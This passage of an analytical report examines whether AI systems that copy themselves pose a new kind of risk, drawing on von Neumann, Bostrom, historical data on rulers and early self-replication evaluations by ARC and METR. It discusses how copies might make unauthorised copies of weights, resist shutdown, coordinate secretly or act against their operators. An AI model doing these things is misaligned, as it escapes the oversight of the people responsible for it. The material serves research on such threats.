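# Whether an AI system that can copy itself at scale is a new kind of risk

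## The argument from copying and what would make a risk new in kind

The argument from copying is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system able to copy itself and run in very large numbers would be a new kind of danger, because the things that have always held powerful people in check would not restrain it. Those who accept the argument tend to conclude that history is a poor guide to the danger. Sceptics point to older things that spread on their own, outlive their makers or act through thousands of people, such as computer worms, companies and states, and conclude that society mostly needs more of the precautions it already takes. The dispute depends on the meaning of "new in kind", a phrase that is hard to define.

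The systems are mostly large language models, programs that read and write text. To train one, developers adjust a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, until its output is good. The weights determine how the model behaves and are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file copies the model and all the results of its training. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in a little over three hours.

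Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model produces one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and each token takes some compute, or processing capacity. From here on, "copy" means one running instance of a model. Many copies can run from the same weights at once, each on its own task. Duplicating the weights file takes almost no resources, but each copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. It helps to ask whether a claim about copying refers to the resources needed to duplicate the file or to run the copies.

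### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Death, slow communication and the difficulty of getting many people to act as one have always limited human power.
2. An AI system that copies itself escapes all three limits.
3. Society's safeguards against dangerous people and groups rely on those limits.
4. So the risk from such a system differs in kind from earlier risks, and experience with those is no guide to it.

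In making arguments like this one, Holden Karnofsky, who has funded and written about AI safety, stresses the size of a population of copies, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton stresses the immortality of a mind that exists as a file.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that is hard to dispute in outline, although the strictness of the limits has varied over time. The telegraph, for example, considerably loosened the second limit.

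Premise 2 combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Copies might outlast any single machine but fail to work together, or exchange what they learn within seconds but pursue different ends. The premise also leaves out limits that human beings do not share. A copy needs chips and power, and somebody who supplies them or fails to notice that they are in use.

Premise 3 gets less attention than it deserves. Conspiracies are ordinarily hard to keep secret because somebody talks. If each member of a plot has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of 100 people has about a 37 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. This protection is a by-product of the differences between people. If 1,000 copies of one model all respond alike to the same situation, their chances of giving the plot away are no longer independent. In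 the extreme case, all 1,000 together have the same 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret as a single copy. Real copies, with different tasks and histories, would presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and experiments are needed to find out where.

Elections similarly rest on the unstated fact that nobody can produce a million adult voters by next week. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the general point that many moral intuitions and practices assume things about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. The paper supports premise 3 only indirectly, because it is mainly about what people might owe to such minds, whose claims to resources and influence could be stronger than any human's. But if a practice breaks down when digital minds are well-meaning, it would break down at least as badly when they are not.

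Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion. They show that some safeguards would lose what they depend on, but calling this a difference in kind also requires a definition of "kind". The claim that experience is no guide requires every relevant safeguard to fail, and many safeguards, such as locks, passwords and power switches, do not depend on death, delay or disagreement. The conclusion also does not establish how large the risk is, since a new kind of risk can be smaller than a familiar one.

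### What "copying" covers

People use the word for at least three different situations, and premise 2 fits some of them better than others.

The most common form of copying by far is a developer running many copies of its own model, as happens whenever a company sells access to an AI assistant. The developer still controls the copies, since it holds the weights, owns or rents the machines, and can stop one copy or all of them. One worry is that the copies, working inside many firms and agencies at once, might act together against the people who run them. The other is that those people might use the copies to do what would otherwise have needed the consent of thousands of employees.

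An AI system might also make unauthorised copies of its weights, which run on hardware without the owner's agreement. This is narrower than self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself without human help during the process. If a researcher lets a model do that on a test machine, the model has self-replicated but has not made an unauthorised copy. To make unauthorised copies, a system would need access to its own weights, which developers of closed models have reason to guard, and enough hardware to run them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a system based on one would need only the hardware. Once unauthorised copies are running, no single party can shut them all down. Defenders have to find every copy, because any they miss may be able to start the process again.

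Finally, a program can spread while it calls a model hosted elsewhere. The weights stay where they are, and the program copies only a small bundle of instructions, stored notes, ordinary software and the credentials that let it send requests to the model over the internet. Almost any machine can hold the bundle, so it spreads more easily than a weights file. It is also easier to stop, because the company that hosts the model can refuse its requests. This works only while the bundle depends on a few hosts that can recognise it. If it can switch between hosts, or fall back on an open-weight model on a machine it controls, one company's refusal matters much less.

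Copies in a developer's data centre can exchange information over a very fast network, but the developer can switch them all off together. If the copies are scattered over other people's machines, no single operator can switch them all off, but they risk detection whenever they communicate, and each must find its own compute. Anyone who argues that a system would have both fast communication and resistance to shutdown therefore has to explain how it would get both.

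### From self-reproducing automata to digital minds

The theory of machines that copy themselves is older than the argument from copying. In lectures in Illinois in December 1949, later published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann discussed a puzzle about complexity. Living things produce others as complicated as themselves, but a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. It seems that any machine that builds another must contain a full description of it plus the rules for building it, which would make each generation of machines simpler than the last.

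His way out was to separate the machine from its description. Write φ(X) for a coded description of a machine X. Let A be a general builder that makes X when it receives φ(X), using up the description as it goes. Let B be a copier that turns one description into two, and let C be a controller that switches the others on in the right order. C has B duplicate φ(X), has A build X from one of the two descriptions, then attaches the other to the new machine and cuts the pair loose. Now take X to be A + B + C itself. The combination

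(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), and the machine has reproduced. There is no circle in this, because the definitions of A, B and C work for any X at all. Von Neumann could also add a further machine D to the description, and the system would then turn out D as a by-product each time it reproduced. A random change in the part of the description that covers D passes to the offspring without harming their ability to reproduce. A change in the part for A, B or C usually leaves them sterile.

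A modern AI model fits von Neumann's scheme fairly well, except for the builder. The weights correspond to the description, any computer can act as the copier, and the work a copy does corresponds to D. But von Neumann imagined his machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of parts, and he put off the question of fuel. An AI system that sets up a copy of itself has to find a machine that can run it, and that machine usually belongs to someone.

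Von Neumann also proposed that machines below some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above that threshold, synthesis "can become explosive", by which he meant that complexity grows as each machine builds one more capable than itself. The argument from copying does not require such growth. A thousand identical copies are no more complex than one. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of mid-century work on self-reproducing machines, von Neumann was interested in producing complex automata that could solve real problems and treated reproduction as a means to that.

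Half a century later, Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described the same ability as a threat. His essay for the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), warned about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. He wrote that these technologies shared an amplifying factor: "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many". A single replicator that doubles every day passes a thousand copies on the tenth day and a million on the twentieth, if it has the resources to keep copying itself.

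Joy gave another reason for setting these technologies apart from nuclear weapons: nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely held information, whereas knowledge alone would be enough for the newer dangers. This argument concerns who can obtain a technology, not whether it can replicate. It applies only partly to AI, since training a leading model takes large facilities but downloading an open-weight one does not.

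Joy, who had spent some 25 years working on computer networks, did not count replication inside them among the grave dangers. He thought it would at worst disable a machine or bring down a network, and that the serious damage would come from things that replicate in the physical world. By that distinction, an AI system that spreads from server to server is one of the milder dangers. The argument from copying has to reject this classification, and it does so on the ground that what spreads can now plan, write software and deal with people. The strength of the argument depends on what the systems can do once they have spread, not just on their ability to replicate.

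The argument took roughly its present form in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman had earlier written about uploads, human minds transferred to computers. The survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences* credits Hanson with studying the economics of minds that can be copied, in work of 1994 and 2008, and Shulman with observing in 2010 that the power to copy, delete and restore minds could improve coordination. Bostrom extended the case to digital minds in general and listed ten advantages they would have over biological ones. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

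Four of the ten are relevant to the argument. Software can "fill the available hardware base" with accurate copies quickly, while a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Brains begin to decay after a few decades, but microprocessors have no such limit. A billion copies of a program could periodically synchronise their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. A "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the coordination problems that every large human group has.

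Bostrom's claim that members of a copy clan rarely disagree about goals is close to true by definition, because he defines a copy clan as having a common goal. The definition doesn't settle whether copies of an actual model, started from the same weights and then put to different work, form a copy clan. Direct memory transfer also requires a standard format for what the minds know, and Bostrom did not expect it to work between every pair of machine minds or among the first generation of uploads. He wrote before large language models existed, so his list is best read as a set of predictions to check against them.

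### Three tests for "new in kind"

None of these writers gives a general criterion for when a risk counts as new in kind. The three tests below are this report's own, made for this comparison, and others could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. A risk counts as new in kind if it passes at least one test.

One test of whether a risk is new in kind is whether its mechanism is new, meaning that the system does something no earlier system could have done at any size. If a large enough group of clerks could have done the same thing, the new system only lowers the cost, and the risk is not new in kind by this test, however alarming the saving may be.

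A difference in quantity can still produce a difference in kind. The physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic argument for this in *More Is Different* (1972). He argued that large collections of simple things have properties that nobody could foresee by extrapolating from a few of them, even though every part obeys the same laws. In one of his examples, ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits at the tip of a pyramid above three hydrogen atoms. It keeps slipping through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it inverts a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has measured it inverting. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, and chemists can ignore the possibility. Quantum mechanics governs all four molecules, but the rate of inversion falls until it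 no longer matters, and the large molecule has a fixed shape that the small one lacks. Anderson added that such changes become sharp in very large systems, as when a liquid freezes.

Anderson's argument gives a reason to examine quantities such as the time a message takes or the chance that a subordinate refuses an order. These might fall so far that a population of copies settles into a state that no human organisation reaches, however many people it hires. In the calculations about conspiracy, for example, secrecy stops decaying with numbers once the members are no longer independent. The argument does not establish whether AI systems actually cross such a line, and Anderson himself allowed that there may be no useful parallel between simple physical cases and complex cultural ones. The idea has lasted well in the natural sciences, and *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) contains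 eight scientists' descriptions of phenomena that emerge in their own fields. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not to presume it in a given case. Anderson closed with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones, and with an exchange in which Fitzgerald observes that the rich are different and Hemingway answers that they have more money. A sceptic could similarly answer that copying only produces more AI systems.

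If faster repairs, more inspectors or stiffer penalties would restore protection, an old safeguard only needs strengthening. It has failed if adding more of it makes no difference because what it acted on is gone. For example, a longer prison sentence deters people because they have a limited number of years to lose, so doubling the sentence does not deter an offender without a lifespan. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, similarly warned that institutions, moral norms and security policies developed through experience with other hazards might not work against the gravest ones.

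Insurers and engineers assume that past experience, with a margin added, bounds the worst case. This assumption fails for what Bostrom called existential risks, in which a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

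That definition depends on permanence. The later paper *Existential Risk* refers to "premature" extinction, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that the adjective is needed because humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe. A regime that nobody could ever remove would also qualify, even without any deaths, if it closed off most of what people might otherwise have achieved. Copying matters here because the death of rulers has been one of the most reliable ways for bad regimes to end, and an AI ruler that could copy itself might never die.

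Bostrom pointed out that trial and error is useless for risks of this sort, because there is no later occasion on which to apply the lesson. Theory and controlled experiment may still bound the worst case, and we have to rely on them where we have no past experience. Before the first atomic test in 1945, for example, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to answer the question by calculation because no experience was relevant. A risk may therefore pass the test for being new in kind at one time and fail it later, because someone has learned more about it.

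*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) argues the opposite view, that fears about superintelligent AI extend familiar patterns. It matches thirteen ways such an AI might go wrong with historical parallels, from Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire to the British East India Company. For AI systems that copy themselves, the parallel is the computer worm, code that spreads faster than people can detect or repair it and that its author can no longer control. The essay aims to make the danger more believable, so someone can think the mechanism is old and still be very alarmed. The parallels are weak as evidence because the essay collects cases where a pattern did serious harm and does not count the conquests that failed or the worms that barely spread. They also do little for the record test. The Inca state fell but humanity carried on, which makes the conquest local and terminal in Bostrom's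 scheme, and a list of local disasters does not limit how bad a global one could be.

### The printing press and an engineered pathogen

The tests are worth trying first on two things that are not AI.

The printing press is a copying machine that changed Europe about as much as any machine has. The tests do not measure importance, however, and by them the press was not new in kind. It probably fails the mechanism test, because enough scribes could have produced the same number of books, though at ruinous expense. A reasonable objection is that scribes each make different mistakes, so more scribes would mean more versions, while a print run gave readers in distant cities very nearly the same page. But scribes can check one another's work, so the difference seems to be one of cost. The defence test is a closer call. Authorities that had once needed to watch a limited number of copyists began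 licensing printers and listing forbidden books, which was the old safeguard on a larger scale. Many forbidden books still circulated, but the controls worked well enough that governments kept them for centuries. The press clearly fails the record test. A book does its harm through readers, who argue, lose interest and die. Even the religious wars that followed (how far printing caused them is disputed) were catastrophes of a sort Europe already knew and could recover from.

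An engineered pathogen gives a different result. Its mechanism is infection, which is older than humanity, so the mechanism isn't new unless an unusual combination of traits counts as one. The evidence on defence is mixed. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Vaccination still gave some protection, and a better vaccine might have given more. Quarantine is less likely to work, because it depends on the sick showing symptoms before they have infected many others, and Bostrom's "doomsday virus" would combine high mortality with a long latent period.

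An engineered pathogen passes the record test. People have always lived with natural disease, and their survival is decent evidence that nature rarely, if ever, produces a disease that could wipe them out. But it is not evidence about what someone might design. The pathogen therefore counts as new in kind because of its worst case, but the way it spreads is not new, since Joy's line about one becoming many applies equally to smallpox.

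## How death, slow messages and the need for helpers have limited human power

The first premise of the argument from copying is that death, slow communication and the difficulty of getting many people to act as one have always limited human power. But a real limit may have had little effect. If most rulers lost power for other reasons long before old age, abolishing death would change less than the argument suggests. The evidence also differs a lot between the three limits. Rulers sometimes die at random moments, so economists can treat their deaths almost as an experiment, and the telegraph made long-distance messages more than a hundred times faster within a few decades. But nobody has ever ruled a country without helpers, so there is no comparison case for the third limit.

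### Death and the problem of succession

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, that succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes. In extracts from his draft posted on Econlib (2005), he began by noting how briefly the main ones lasted. Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving the economy towards markets. Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether these regimes were brief by lucky accident, in which case later ones could learn from them and last indefinitely.

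Caplan argued that "succession is the key to longevity", because a totalitarian regime needs successors as committed as its founders. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders have contact with them or fall dangerously behind, and that contact weakens the leaders' commitment. He therefore saw danger in any technology that helps solve the succession problem and in any movement towards a world government, which would leave no other countries to compare with. He later applied the idea to the Soviet collapse, arguing on Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation lost power because it was too half-hearted to kill on the scale that Stalin would have.

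The politics blog Abandoned Footnotes describes a similar sequence that is common, though not universal, in communist dictatorships, in which a period of radical policy and heavy repression gives way to a milder one with more emphasis on material benefits. Examples are the shifts from Stalin to Khrushchev, from Mao to Deng, and from Ulbricht to Honecker in East Germany. North Korea, now under the third generation of the Kim family, is the obvious exception.

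These examples are hand-picked, and a fuller count supports Caplan much less. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime, meaning the group in power and its rules for governing, was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. Most of the regimes that fell after a ruler's death gave way to another dictatorship. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor attribute the regimes' survival to the people a ruler leaves behind, who chose to support him and would risk their privileges by fighting over the succession.

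The gap between 87 and 43 per cent doesn't measure the effect of death, because a regime whose leader fell to a revolt was already in trouble. But the 87 per cent survival rate alone is a problem for Caplan, because many more regimes should have fallen if succession were usually fatal. A leader's death matters more where one person had gathered all the power: 22 per cent of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, against 6 per cent of those with a strong party or similar institution.

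I think the two accounts mostly fit together if we separate a regime's survival from its policies. The Soviet Communist Party outlived Stalin by 38 years, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs, but both changed course soon after Stalin and Mao died. Death seems to have limited how long one person's aims could direct a state much more than it limited how long the ruling group stayed in power.

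Death is also the most common way for entrenched rulers to leave power. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had concentrated power in their own hands and held it for at least twenty years, 40 per cent died in office. The share was 50 per cent for those aged 65 or over. Many of these rulers would have stayed in power longer had they not died, though we can't say how much longer, because they would still have faced revolts, coups and wars.

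### Leaders' deaths as an experiment

It is hard to tell how much difference leaders make by looking at ordinary changes of leader, because a bad economy can bring a leader down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy.

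Their data covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, which might reflect unrest, and cases with too little data or with two deaths close together. That left 57 deaths. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

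Growth is noisy, so some change would show up even if leaders were irrelevant. Suppose growth in a country varies from year to year with variance σ², and each average covers T years. If leaders make no difference, the gap between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/T. Jones and Olken divided the square of each observed gap by this amount and averaged the results:

J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

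J should be about 1 if leaders do not matter, and larger if they do. It was 1.31 for the whole sample. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two chosen at random, this implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For autocrats, J was 1.62 and the effect was about 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared, as expected.

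The results support the idea that a ruler's death interrupts a country's course, but they do not show that it usually improves growth. Averaged over all 57 cases, growth barely changed. In Mozambique, output per head shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year afterwards. Elsewhere, a ruler's death was followed by decline.

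Constraints on the ruler seem to explain much of the difference between autocracies and democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. Democracies may also choose successors who resemble their predecessors, and then the test would find no effect even if each leader had a large influence.

Growth is at best an indirect measure of power. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in wars after leaders' deaths, but wars are too rare for this to tell us much. Their method also reveals more about leaders in general than about any particular one. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. So we can be fairly confident that autocrats matter, but much less confident about which ones helped or did harm.

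### How long empires last

If the deaths of rulers set the limit on states, states would last about as long as reigns. They have lasted far longer. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, with a mean of about 220 years. On his estimate, the share of empires that survive beyond t centuries is

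e^(−0.46t)

About 37 per cent of the empires alive at the start of any century are gone by its end, half are gone after 150 years, and one in ten lasts 500 years. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* lists lifespans from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia to 1,000 for Elam, in what is now Iran.

If the lifespans of empires follow an exponential distribution, an empire that has lasted four centuries is exactly as likely to fall in the next decade as one founded last year, so empires do not age the way people do. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, also found an exponential distribution among 168 empires over five thousand years, with a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210.

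Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in *The vulnerability of aging states*. Across hundreds of premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. This would suggest that young states accumulate something that weakens them, and the paper mentions inequality and environmental damage as candidates. I would not lean heavily on either result, because both depend on when historians say that a state began and ended. The database that Ciliberti used counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Arbesman's dates come from lists that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the late 1970s, and Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that these lists summarise even older research. Historians at the time gave the Medes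 a realm stretching from the middle of modern Turkey to central Iran or beyond, for instance, but the firm evidence covers only part of the Zagros mountains.

The rough magnitudes are still useful, because even large dating errors would not erase a tenfold difference. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. This corresponds to an average reign of about 14 years, so an empire with Arbesman's mean lifetime would span about fifteen reigns of that length. A person's chance of dying rises with age, so if old age had ended most reigns, we might expect a reign to have become more likely to end the longer it lasted. It did not, which hints that other causes often ended reigns first, although emperors came to the throne at very different ages, which would blur the pattern.

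Institutions were outliving their members long before computers existed. They still ended, and the deaths of their rulers do not explain when.

### From Roman roads to the telegraph

Slow messages limited power because a ruler could not direct events he would not hear about for a month. *Orbis* (Scheidel, 2015) describes a model, also called ORBIS, that estimates how long journeys took and what they cost in the Roman world around 200 CE. According to ISAW's *Travel the Roman Empire with Stanford Orbis*, the model links some 750 places by road, river and sea, and allows for fourteen ways of travelling by road, from walking to relays of horses.

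A map made with the model, reproduced in Brilliant Maps' *Travel Time from Ancient Rome*, shows the core of the empire within a week of the capital and its edges more than a month away. One of the longer journeys, from London to Constantinople, took 50 days in summer, according to the blog niepelt.ch. At that pace a question and its answer would take 100 days, so two officials at opposite ends of the empire could manage three or four exchanges a year. Couriers with fresh horses would have been faster on land, but still too slow for an emperor to run a frontier war from his palace.

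Rome dealt with slow messages by giving distant governors soldiers and wide freedom to act, but this also gave them the means to rebel. In the civil wars that began in 193 CE, the governors of Britain, Syria and Upper Pannonia, on the Danube, each tried to become emperor. An emperor could be slow to learn of a rebellion, but the more basic problem was that he needed other people to command his legions.

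The telegraph nearly removed the delay in long-distance messages. In the early nineteenth century, a letter from London to India, carried by sailing ship around Africa, could take half a year. Steamships cut this to little more than a month, and by the 1870s a telegram took hours. If slow messages had been the main limit on rulers' power, we would expect much larger and much longer-lasting empires after about 1870.

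The best evidence on this comes from *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), which maps more than 1,600 political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE. States became far larger after about 500 BCE and again after about 1500 CE, but they did not become longer-lived. Both increases in size began well before the telegraph. With few exceptions, the data set includes only states that lasted at least 50 years, so it misses most of those that failed quickly. It was also not built to test the effects of communication.

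The British Empire is the most relevant case, since it depended on undersea cables more than any other empire. In 1859, before a lasting cable had crossed the Atlantic or reached India, it covered about 10.4 million square kilometres on Bennett and colleagues' map. By 1920 it covered around 35 million, on common estimates. The cables may well have helped it to expand, but half a century later nearly all of it was gone. Taagepera pairs it with the Mongol Empire, whose messages travelled no faster than a horse, as a state that held an enormous area for only a short time.

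Fast messages also help the people a ruler depends on. In March 1917, with Petrograd in revolt, the chief of staff of the Russian army telegraphed the commanders at the front to ask whether Nicholas II should abdicate. They all replied in favour within hours, and he abdicated that day. If they had relied on couriers, the generals would have needed weeks to learn that they agreed, and the Tsar might have used that time to divide them.

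Faster communication probably let rulers control more of what happened beneath them, though it does not seem to have made them any harder to remove. Stalin, Hitler and Mao had the telegraph, telephones and radio, and they reached further into ordinary people's lives than any Roman emperor could. I find this a partly persuasive argument that the length of a regime is the wrong thing to measure.

### Passing orders down a hierarchy

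Helpers limit a ruler even when they are loyal. The economist Oliver Williamson explained why in a 1967 paper, *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. One person can directly supervise only a few others, so a larger organisation needs more layers, and part of an instruction is lost each time it passes from one layer to the next. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which a story or drawing passed from person to person soon became unrecognisable. Subordinates with their own aims make the loss worse.

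In the simplest version, each layer carries out a fraction α of what the layer above intended. After n layers the fraction left is αⁿ. If α is 90 per cent and there are six layers below the top, this gives

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so the people at the bottom do only about 53 per cent of what the person at the top wanted. At 99 per cent per layer the result would be 94 per cent, and at 70 per cent it would be only 12.

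Even with these losses, a large organisation can achieve more than a small one. Suppose each person supervises seven others. Six layers down there are 7⁶, or about 118,000, workers, who do as much of what the leader wants as 62,500 perfectly obedient ones would. Another layer would multiply the number of workers by seven and the useful work by 6.3. Each added layer therefore raises the number of workers needed per unit of useful work by about 11 per cent. At some point a firm that cares about profit will stop expanding, though a conqueror who doesn't care about the cost might carry on.

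The 90 per cent figure is only an illustration. The model also leaves out much of what real organisations do to limit the loss, such as sending inspectors or letting the leader speak directly to people several layers down. The telegraph made both easier and could deliver instructions within an hour, but it did little to stop a governor from ignoring them.

Jones and Olken's results hint that a ruler's power depends on having a working administration to carry out his orders. They found no effect of leaders on growth in the poorest countries, and tentatively suggested that weak state institutions there might leave a leader with little ability to influence anything.

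### Supporters who can leave

Unlike Williamson's managers, who garble their orders but stay loyal, the helpers in selectorate theory might change sides. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Every leader has one, even an absolute ruler, because somebody has to collect the taxes and guard the palace. If enough of its members go over to a challenger, the leader loses power.

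A stripped-down version of the theory shows what keeps them loyal. Let the selectorate have S members and the winning coalition W, and let the state have revenue R each year. The ruler pays each supporter z a year. To win supporters over, a challenger can promise them the whole revenue in his first year, which is R/W each. After that he will choose a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate, so someone who defects has only a W/S chance of a place in it. If supporters value a payment next year at a fraction δ of the same payment now, they stay loyal when

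z/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (W/S) × z

The left side is the value of staying with the ruler for good. The right side is the challenger's one-off payment plus the chance of a place in his coalition later. Rearranging gives the smallest share of revenue that the ruler has to spend on supporters:

Wz/R = (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

If δ = 0.9, a ruler who needs 1,000 supporters out of a party of a million has to spend about 10 per cent of revenue on them and can use the rest as he likes. One who needs half of the selectorate has to spend 18 per cent. (In the full theory, leaders can also provide public goods, which become the cheaper way to keep support as the coalition grows.) The lower cost of a small coalition explains why dictators like to have a small inner circle drawn from a large pool of eager replacements. But however large the pool, a ruler still has to spend some revenue on supporters.

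The share of revenue a ruler must spend on supporters also rises when they stop counting on the future. At δ = 0.5, the ruler with 1,000 supporters has to spend about half of the revenue. A visibly ill ruler is in a similar position, because he can't credibly promise to keep paying for another twenty years. So death limits a ruler's power partly through the helpers, who start looking for someone else before he has died.

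This is also why autocrats tend to avoid naming an heir, who could become a rival centre of support. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, the successor forced him out of that post, and the country's elite hurried to declare their loyalty to the new president. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

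The share of leaders removed by coups understates the danger from helpers. Coups, in which the army or other insiders remove a leader without mass protests, account for only 10 per cent of the exits of leaders who had ruled for twenty years or more, while revolts account for 24 per cent. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz add that coups and revolts often go together, since it is usually the security forces that refuse to protect the leader from the crowd, or remove him once the crowd is large enough. The figures also leave out rulers who couldn't manage their supporters well enough to last twenty years.

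Keeping helpers loyal can also make them less useful. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on dictatorships and disasters like that invasion, models a ruler whose repression raises the stakes of losing power.

Such a ruler chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, and those who are better informed cannot stop a bad decision. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model the factions within a state, each of which decides whether to accept the existing order or rebel at some loss to itself. In their model, a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power, because inequality between the factions has built up and a little discontent can set off a sudden collapse. Both papers offer possible mechanisms. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test theirs, and checked only how far its results depended on their assumptions.

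### Which limits did the work

The need for helpers seems to have ended most autocrats' rule before death could. According to Good Authority, autocrats who left power by some route other than death had ruled for an average of seven years, against sixteen for those who died in office. Immortality would not help a ruler who loses the army after seven years. Death becomes the main limit only for the minority who keep their supporters loyal into old age.

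Slow communication seems to have limited rulers the least of the three. Technology has largely removed this limit but not the other two, and rulers went on falling much as before. This suggests that dependence on helpers restrained rulers more than slow messages did, though that conclusion rests partly on elimination. Railways, mass schooling and nationalism spread in the same decades as the telegraph, and any of them might have made empires harder to hold, hiding an advantage that fast messages gave rulers. The evidence on helpers is also weaker than the evidence on death. Jones and Olken could study 57 leaders' deaths with more or less random timing, but there is no similar test for helpers because no country's ruler has ever stopped needing soldiers and officials.

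The premise that death, slow messages and the need for helpers have limited human power therefore holds up reasonably well, but these limits interact and are not equally important. A ruler who could not die would still have to pay the palace guard. Replacing the guard with AI systems would free even a mortal ruler from the need for helpers, the limit that brought down most of his predecessors.

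## What AI systems have done when tested on copying themselves

Researchers can test the first part of Premise 2 of the argument from copying, which is whether an AI system can set up another working copy of itself. To do this, the system has to obtain a set of weights, find a machine with enough memory and processing power, gain access to it, get the model running there, and pass on instructions so that the copy can continue. Experimenters have usually tested some of these steps and supplied the rest, so a success rate means little unless we know what they supplied.

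### Early tests

AI systems did poorly in the first tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, found that the model could not replicate effectively on its own. The group's testing team became METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In December 2023 the team published results for four agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and act on the results. The agents attempted twelve tasks related to surviving and spreading without human control and completed only the easiest ones.

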